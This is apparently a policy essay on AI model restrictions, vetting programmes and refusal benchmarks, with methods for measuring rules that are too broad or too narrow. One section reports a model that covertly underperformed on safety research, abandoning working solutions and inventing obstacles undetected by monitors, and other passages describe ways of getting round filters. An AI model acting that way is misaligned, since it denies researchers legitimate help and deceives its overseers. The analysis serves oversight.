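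Hidden limits also make replication difficult. A company can change them on any day, so two careful groups could get different results in June and July and never find out why. Similar confusion arose even with visible fallback. When Fable 5 returned after the government's export order, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made it less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company took a day to show that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The benchmarking company could settle the question because fallback leaves a trace, whereas a steering vector would have left none.

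### Whether visible limits are easier to evade

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could ship quickly with very few false alarms. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes this explanation from the company's developer account.

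Showing users a notice when a limit applies does make the limit easier to probe. A user who sees the notice can reword a request until the notice disappears, and learns something from every attempt. With a hidden limit, the user has to judge the quality of the answers instead. If the limit cuts the success rate from 80% to 60%, the user would need to run about 80 tasks with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

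But 160 tasks is an afternoon's work for a frontier AI company, while many students couldn't afford it. Secrecy therefore works worst against the well-funded rivals Anthropic wanted to stop. The secrecy also can't last long once the company discloses the policy, and a company that doesn't disclose it is deceiving its customers outright.

Anthropic has better ways to deal with users who probe the classifier. It keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days by default, so staff can act on the record if a user sends fifty versions of a blocked request. The notice that a request was blocked can name the general topic without revealing what triggered the classifier.

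One drawback of making a filter visible is more false alarms, which the company warned users they might see as it refined the new classifiers. Suppose a hidden filter would affect 300 requests in a million and a visible one 3,000. The visible filter interrupts ten times as many requests, but each affected user knows to rephrase or try another model, while users affected by the hidden filter may build on a bad answer. For research, the visible filter is clearly better. Hiding a limit isn't defensible for a whole topic, but it might be for a single account if the company has strong evidence that the account is running an attack, keeps a log, and shows the log to an outside auditor.

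### Whether the limit still applies

It is unclear whether the limit on AI development applies to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's product page describes safeguards for cybersecurity and biology only, and promotes the model for machine-learning research, including experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. Mowshowitz describes the safeguards that Mythos 5.2 relaxes as "primarily in biology and cybersecurity". These descriptions suggest that Anthropic has dropped the limit or made it too narrow to mention, but the company may just not have listed it. Anyone planning a study with Fable can check by asking Anthropic in writing and by trying a few ordinary requests about training pipelines to see whether a notice appears.

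| Area | What public Fable does with a flagged request | Who can get more |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Passes it to Opus 4.8 | Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program |
| Biology | Passes it to Opus 5 | Applicants to the Life Sciences Verification Program |
| Frontier AI development | Passed it to Opus 4.8 in June 2026; unclear for Fable 5.2 | No equivalent programme on the product page |

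If the limit still applies, a safety researcher has no obvious way to get an exemption. The cyber programme might help someone who studies how AI agents break out of test environments. It wouldn't help with a data-filtering project like *Deep Ignorance*, because that involves a pretraining pipeline, one of the three things Anthropic named. Research on devices that verify how a data centre uses its chips could look like accelerator design. The limit should mostly not affect interpretability work or research on small models trained to lie.

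Lambert argues in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic should have set up a programme giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. This would be fairly easy to add, since the company already runs two access programmes. Applicants could describe their project, the size of the models they plan to train and what they will publish. Anthropic could limit the exemption to work on models well below the frontier, which would cover most academic work and give competitors very little help.

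### What vetting checks

Van de Meer went through Anthropic's free cyber vetting programme in September 2026. He showed government photo ID, filled in a form about his work, and supplied evidence that anyone could check, including his blog and public profiles. Anthropic's safeguards team reviewed the application, and he got access.

Anthropic lets vetted users do work with a legitimate defensive purpose, such as exploiting a flaw during an authorised test. It still blocks them from developing ransomware, which almost only criminals do.

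In October Anthropic combined this programme with Project Glasswing, which had given Mythos to organisations that protect critical software. Security teams now apply for one of three levels of access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). These are Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access (Blanco, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, 2026). Users accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters (LeMagIT, *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

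Levels of access are a good idea, because somebody who analyses malware doesn't need a model that will attack a network. Exemptions by subject are useful for the same reason. In June, Anthropic planned for its biology programme to lift the biology safeguards for approved scientists and leave the cyber ones on.

### Who gets left out

Van de Meer works independently and still passed Anthropic's vetting, so Anthropic doesn't exclude every independent researcher. But he has blogged about technology since 2003, and a doctoral student with no publications would struggle to produce the same kind of evidence, even if her project was better.

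Approval covers an organisation, not an individual, and only an authorised administrator can apply. Van de Meer's approval wouldn't cover him on an employer's account. A university student would have to persuade whoever manages the account to apply, and a cautious administrator might not want to vouch for a project on malware. When Van de Meer applied, organisations whose contracts stop Anthropic from storing their data could not join.

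A government can also change foreign researchers' status overnight, as the June order on Fable did. Anthropic already blocks users in China, and identity checks make it easier to exclude people by nationality. A programme should record what it needs nationality for and use it for nothing else.

These are mostly inferences from the requirements, since we can't learn from one successful application about the people Anthropic turned down. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its approval rates for universities, independent researchers and each region.

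Letting others vouch for people would also help. Universities could do this for their students, as Longpre and colleagues proposed for safe harbours. Someone without an institution could rely on two referees with a record of reporting flaws responsibly.

### When a company vets its rivals and critics

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before the company opened a formal programme. By early June, Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments. Axios observes that AI companies now help decide which security firms can compete, because a firm without the best model may not match one that has it.

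Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, which already runs on Mythos. A start-up that makes a competing code scanner has to ask Anthropic for access to the same model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has refused anyone to protect its own product, but a competitor it refused would have grounds to suspect this and no way to check.

Critics are in a similar position. A researcher who wants to show that Mythos is unsafe needs permission from Anthropic, the company she may embarrass, and Anthropic stores what she types. In June it promised to use the stored data only for safety, to log each time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The promise is sensible, but "safety" is broad enough to let Anthropic use a critic's unpublished jailbreak.

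Appeals are the weakest part. The safeguards team that applies the company's rules also decides each application, so an appeal to the same team would be little help to a rival or a critic. As with any case-by-case permission, applicants need a deadline for decisions, a reason for each refusal and an appeal to a reviewer with no stake in the company. The reviewer would need to see confidential details about misuse, but security firms and auditors routinely handle such material. For the largest models, a regulator could reasonably make these protections a condition of running a two-version system.

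### Researchers who turn to open-weight models

When a public model refuses to help researchers, they can use one that nobody controls. There is limited evidence that they do. In September 2026 Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like chemical, helps remove human cells from a patient's sample so that the DNA of any microbes is easier to read.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a molecular biology question on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded its answer 75%. Four open-weight models also answered and scored from 60% to 85%, depending on the model and how long it was allowed to think. DeepSeek's best answer scored 85% and cost five cents. The article concludes that biologists working in areas the classifier tends to block will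 need a backup model.

This test used one prompt, and one of the two authors graded the answers. It shows that the switch can work, but it doesn't measure how many people switch. Lambert offers a little more evidence. He says that the events of June strengthened his motivation to build open models and that his peers felt the same, though he was already building them.

If many researchers did move, Anthropic could no longer watch for misuse among them, and its filters would protect less than they seem to. The filters do the most good on dangerous questions that open models can't answer, so they should be strictest on those.

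Safety researchers can often switch to another model without losing anything. A student who trains a small model to lie, for example, would use open weights anyway. But someone who studies how Fable itself behaves can't use another model, so an exemption matters more to her than to a biologist who just needs a good assistant.

### A restriction that nobody wrote

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the user. OpenAI had not put this limit there. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

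To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, so the safety framing reduced its output by more than a third. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

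The drop coincided with signs of ethical doubt in the model. Many of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitors, sound bad out of context. The model seems to have mistakenly judged the work by what it resembled, as a crude filter would. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but couldn't identify the exact cause.

Vetting can't fix this, because a company could remove every classifier for an approved safety researcher and she would still get worse help than a colleague who wanted to make models more capable. She could get better help by hiding the purpose of her work from the model. But filters and access programmes depend on people describing their work honestly, and it would be perverse to reward safety researchers for being dishonest.

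OpenAI's method is a better remedy. Any company can write pairs of tasks that differ only in the stated purpose, run them on each new model before release and publish the difference in results. Outside researchers can do the same unless the company is secretly degrading answers, in which case they couldn't tell its policy from the model's own reluctance. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly, and a researcher who gets an open refusal at least knows she needs to use something else.

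## Measuring whether a restriction is too broad or too narrow

To judge a restriction, evaluators have to test it on both cases it should stop and cases it should allow, and count the mistakes of each kind. A chatbot that refuses every biology question would get full marks on a test that checked only whether it helps people make weapons, and one that answers everything would get full marks on a test that checked only whether it holds up scientists. Biosecurity researchers have recently tested AI models for both kinds of mistakes, and drafters can use much of the same method on laws and publication review.

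### How BioTIER works

BioTIER is a benchmark of 542 biology questions that SecureBio introduced in July 2026. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the questions by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each one over three rounds, according to Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*. The questions fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Questions | Typical subjects | Who should get an answer |
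|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live dangerous pathogens, evading DNA-order screening | Nobody, except specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | General methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Each model gets two scores. The refusal score is the share of the 398 questions in the first two tiers that the model refuses, because a model open to the public should refuse questions from both tiers when general users ask them. The answer score is the share of the remaining 144 questions that the model answers.

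Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models every question ten times. If the company's filter blocked a question, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings counted as an answer, while vague or merely related information counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

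### What the scores show

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions it should have refused, the most of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the fewest. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the questions it should have refused. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions.

The tradeoff between safety and usefulness was better for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the hazardous questions, nearly as many as Sonnet 4.6. Apart from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the most cautious Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4% of the harmless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rose from 45.5% in May to 73.5% in July, apparently because Google put a filter in front of the model, and its answer score barely changed.

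SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of a restriction that was broader than necessary. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% on 5 November, an increase of about 28 questions, while its refusal score stayed near 99%. The change came from the filter, so Anthropic had been blocking about a fifth of the harmless questions without any security gain that the benchmark could detect. The filter may still be too broad, since older Claude models answered far more of the questions, though a more capable model could justify a wider safety margin.

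Restrictions can also loosen over time. Grok 4.7's refusal score fell from 88.5% to about 80% in the month from early October, while its answer score, already near the maximum, rose only slightly.

A regulator should ask for results by subject as well as the two totals, because the totals can hide a serious gap. One subject, which Marshall and colleagues left unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous questions that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that subject.

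### What the benchmark leaves out

BioTIER's harmless questions are harder to classify than ordinary ones. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless tier cover subjects close to the boundary with harmful ones, such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons, and most of the wrongful refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were on those themes. A teacher preparing a lesson on cells would be refused far less often than the score suggests.

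The benchmark also treats SecureBio's own policy as correct. Someone who thinks the public should have general methods for engineering viruses would count some middle-tier refusals as mistakes. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) argue in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that no benchmark can prescribe the correct level of refusal, because that depends on values and on who has access. A regulator who disagrees with SecureBio can still use the questions, but would have to re-sort them.

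BioTIER doesn't check whether an answer is accurate enough to help an attacker. It also leaves out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English. These omissions slightly weaken the conclusion about Opus 5.5, because its earlier filter might have caught disguised requests that the benchmark doesn't include. Anthropic similarly said that it kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter while it worked on making the classifiers more robust. To show that a filter was broader than necessary, a company should have testers try to bypass it before and after narrowing it.

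To test what happens when the danger is hidden, Wintermute and colleagues wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 with a hazard concealed in an attached file or dataset. One routine task was to design proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein that could be identified as a toxin only from the attached sequence.

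The test covered 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. They refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from company filters that seemed to react to words such as "pathogen". GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. These filters were both too broad and too narrow, and making them stricter would mostly have blocked more routine work such as antivenom research.

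*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of mistake in one number, *Youden's J*. It is the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a perfect filter scores 1 and a filter that refuses both at the same rate scores 0. By BioTIER's figures, Opus 5.5 went from about 0.36 (0.99 − 0.627) to 0.56 (0.99 − 0.433). In *RefusalBench*'s own tests, Grok 4.20 had the best J of 19 models but ranked seventh by how often it refused.

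J is reliable only if the requests are sorted correctly. In Weidener and colleagues' main test, the riskiest tier includes requests with a legitimate research purpose, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. A model therefore improves its J by refusing to help with a possible antidote. The formula also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad and ignores how often each kind of request occurs.

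### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a company receives 10,000 harmless requests close to the boundary and 100 hazardous ones (both numbers are invented). The table starts with Opus 5.5's two answer scores and a 99% refusal rate, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Harmless requests blocked | Hazardous requests blocked | Harmless blocked per hazardous one |
|---|---|---|---|
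| 29 October: answers 37.3% | 6,270 | 99 | 63 |
| 5 November: answers 56.7% | 4,330 | 99 | 44 |
| A much better filter: answers 99% | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 5 November, but only one hazardous request | 4,330 | 0.99 on average | About 4,370 |

The last column gives the number of harmless requests blocked for each hazardous one blocked. It is the ratio of harmless to hazardous requests, multiplied by the share of harmless requests blocked and divided by the share of hazardous requests blocked. For 5 November that is 100 × 0.433 ÷ 0.99, or about 44. A company can lower this number by improving its filter, but it can't control how rare hazardous requests are, and the rarer they are, the higher the number.

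About 98% of the requests blocked by the November filter are harmless, so a blocked request is weak evidence against a user. If a company suspended every account with a blocked request, almost everyone it punished would be innocent. Passing the request to an older model instead would do much less damage.

Blocking 44 harmless requests for each hazardous one may still be justified. If each blocked harmless request wastes $20 of somebody's time, the November filter costs $86,600, or about $875 for each hazardous request it stops. That cost is worthwhile if more than about one in a billion of those hazardous requests would otherwise lead to a pandemic costing $1 trillion. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its August update then cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests.

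Whether a restriction is too broad also depends on the alternative. Mowshowitz argues that people annoyed by Fable's filters should compare Fable with the older Opus model, because the public was never going to get the unrestricted version. That is a fair defence of launching with a crude filter, but not of keeping it once a better one is available.

On these figures, the October filter blocked 1,940 more harmless requests than the November one and stopped no more hazardous ones, so the size of the possible catastrophe doesn't justify the extra blocking. But a benchmark with 398 hazardous questions can easily miss a small difference. If the October filter did stop one more hazardous request in 100, the extra blocking cost $38,800, which would be worth paying if that request had more than about a one in 26 million chance of causing the pandemic.

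Someone can defend almost any filter this way, so the company should also have to show that blocking the request makes a difference. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 questions. If its answer to a question is as good as Opus's, stopping Opus from answering prevents very little. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones in capability, so the benefit of a strict filter on one company's model may not last long.

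### Scientists who got round the limits

There is also evidence that filters and access rules are too narrow. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. They reached Claude from regions Anthropic doesn't serve or through covert resellers. The company withheld their names and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

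Anthropic's filters worked largely as intended in two cases. In the first, someone using a platform that served dozens of life scientists asked for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier blocked the requests, but the platform's developer had set it up to send refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit descriptions of the research. In the second case, a bird flu researcher could get help only from weaker models, which Anthropic thinks contributed mostly clerical work.

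The classifier mostly allowed the other three projects. Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and Anthropic had not designed the classifier to block such work.

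Outside experts thought innocent explanations were plausible. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), said that the pathogens were current public health threats and that military institutes also do defensive research. He said that hiding one's location can be a sign of a secret weapons programme, but that scientists may also do it to get access to the best tools. Anthropic erred on the side of caution in all five cases, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

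The filters stopped or limited two of the five projects and allowed the other three. If all five were dangerous, the filters missed three, and if all five were legitimate, they wrongly obstructed two. This evidence therefore can't show whether the filters should be tighter or looser. Anyone measuring a restriction should keep a third category for cases that experts can't classify, and report the error rates twice, once counting those cases as dangerous and once as legitimate.

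The five cases also don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic picked them for being notable. Its wider search is more informative, covering 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Even in this group, which was chosen for suspicion, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm when the user's intent is unclear, and that companies need to know who their users are. That seems right for ambiguous cases. But vetting users can also be too broad or too narrow, so someone has to measure that too.

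### Measuring laws and publication review

Companies can already publish how often their models comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report false alarms on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each version they offer. The separate results would show whether vetted scientists get more help than the public.

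An agency or journal that reviews research can keep a similar record:

| What to count | How the number can mislead |
|---|---|
| Applications | They may fall because the rule scared people off, or because the field lost interest |
| Refusals | A low rate may mean that only people sure of approval applied |
| Days to a decision, for the typical case and the slowest tenth | Officials can stop the clock by asking for more documents |
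| Appeals, and the share that succeed | People rarely appeal if they get no reasons or fear annoying the reviewer |
| Projects dropped or changed | Some would have failed anyway |

The agency should break these figures down by subject, type of employer and nationality, because the average can look reasonable even when a rule shuts out independent researchers. It should also count exemptions. Anthropic, for example, told applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might get exemptions, and it could publish how many applicants asked for one and how many got one.

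Appeals are informative only if applicants know why they were rejected. Anthropic has a separate programme that gives scientists free credits, and it sends no individual replies to applicants it doesn't approve. That is tolerable because those scientists can still buy access. If an agency did the same with licences to do research or publish papers, rejected applicants wouldn't know what to contest, and the agency would have no record of its mistakes.

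Reviewers can also be tested directly, much as SecureBio tests models. An outside panel could write fake applications, agree on the right decision for each, and slip them in among real ones. A journal could give its reviewers papers that have been public for years without causing harm, along with a few that experts agree should have had parts removed.

The test needs enough cases to rule out a high error rate. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a tool for screening AI agents' plans for writing genomes, reports that the tool refused none of 288 legitimate plans. At the 95% confidence level, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 1.03%. In general, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. An agency that planted 30 harmless applications and approved them all could therefore still be refusing up to one in ten. The *BioFirewall*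 plans also only varied the details within fixed templates, so the result is weak evidence of how the tool would handle a real scientist's wording.

The agency has to look outside its own files to find what a rule misses. It can audit a random sample of approved projects and test whether models just below a computing threshold have the abilities the rule was supposed to control.

### Finding researchers who never applied

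An agency's records leave out anyone who read the rule, talked to a lawyer and chose another topic. Talking only to people who still do the work, as Longpre and colleagues did, misses them too.

A survey should start with a list of everyone who worked in the affected and neighbouring fields before the rule, compiled from old papers, grants and conference programmes. An independent body should run it and keep the answers confidential. It could ask whether people had dropped, delayed, moved or narrowed a project, and why, then have experts judge whether the rule actually covered the work. People angry about the rule are more likely to reply, so the surveyors should follow up with a random sample of those who don't.

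An agency's records can understate how much harmless research a rule stops, because they omit projects that researchers abandon without applying. Suppose an agency refuses 20 of 200 applications, and an outside panel finds that five of the refusals were mistakes. A survey also finds 100 projects that researchers abandoned without applying, and experts judge that 60 of these were harmless and would have been approved. The rule has then stopped 65 projects it should have allowed, and only five of them appear in the agency's records.

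People don't always know why they dropped an idea, so it helps to compare publications as well. If papers on the restricted subject fall by 30% and papers on a similar, unrestricted subject fall by 10%, the rule may explain the difference. It may also have pushed researchers from the restricted subject into the other, which would exaggerate the effect.

### Warning signs

A restriction is probably too broad if:

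- reviewers eventually approve a large share of what they first stopped, as they did with nearly half the projects in the 2014 research pause
- narrowing the rule or filter lets through no more hazardous work
- lawyers advise people in unrelated fields to drop projects
- refusals depend on alarming words or on nationality, and not on what the work could do
- researchers with ordinary projects routinely move to other models or other countries

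It is probably too narrow if:

- people who are refused get equally good help elsewhere
- testers succeed by rewording a request or hiding the hazard in a data file
- systems just below the threshold have the abilities the rule was meant to control
- reviewers approve the hazardous applications that testers planted
- accidents involve work that nobody had to report

Some evidence is ambiguous. A scientist who disguises her location might be evading a necessary control or an unreasonable one, and the agency has to look at her work to find out which.

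### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A test done at launch soon goes out of date. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models after a few weeks, and the refusal scores of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. A company should therefore publish both scores every month and whenever it changes a filter.

A law can't change every month, but it can require the agency to publish its figures every six months and can expire after two years unless the legislature renews it. With an expiry date, officials have to show that the restriction is still useful. Otherwise, researchers have to persuade officials to remove it, and the people whose projects never started are badly placed to do that.

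An expiry date does little to limit a restriction if the agency that imposed it can keep renewing it indefinitely, as with secrecy orders on US patent applications. Someone outside the agency should decide whether to renew a restriction, and the agency should have to show that the danger remains, that people can't easily get the same information or ability elsewhere, and that a narrower rule wouldn't work.

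If restrictions expire on a set date, a deadlocked legislature could let a necessary control on pandemic viruses lapse. A single 90-day extension would reduce that risk, and rules about slow-changing hazards could have longer terms than rules about model abilities.

Some events should bring a review forward, such as an open-weight model matching the restricted one, applicants winning more than a quarter of their appeals, or a serious accident involving something the rule didn't cover. The law should set these conditions before the restriction takes effect, since an agency that sets them later can choose ones that wouldn't trigger a review.
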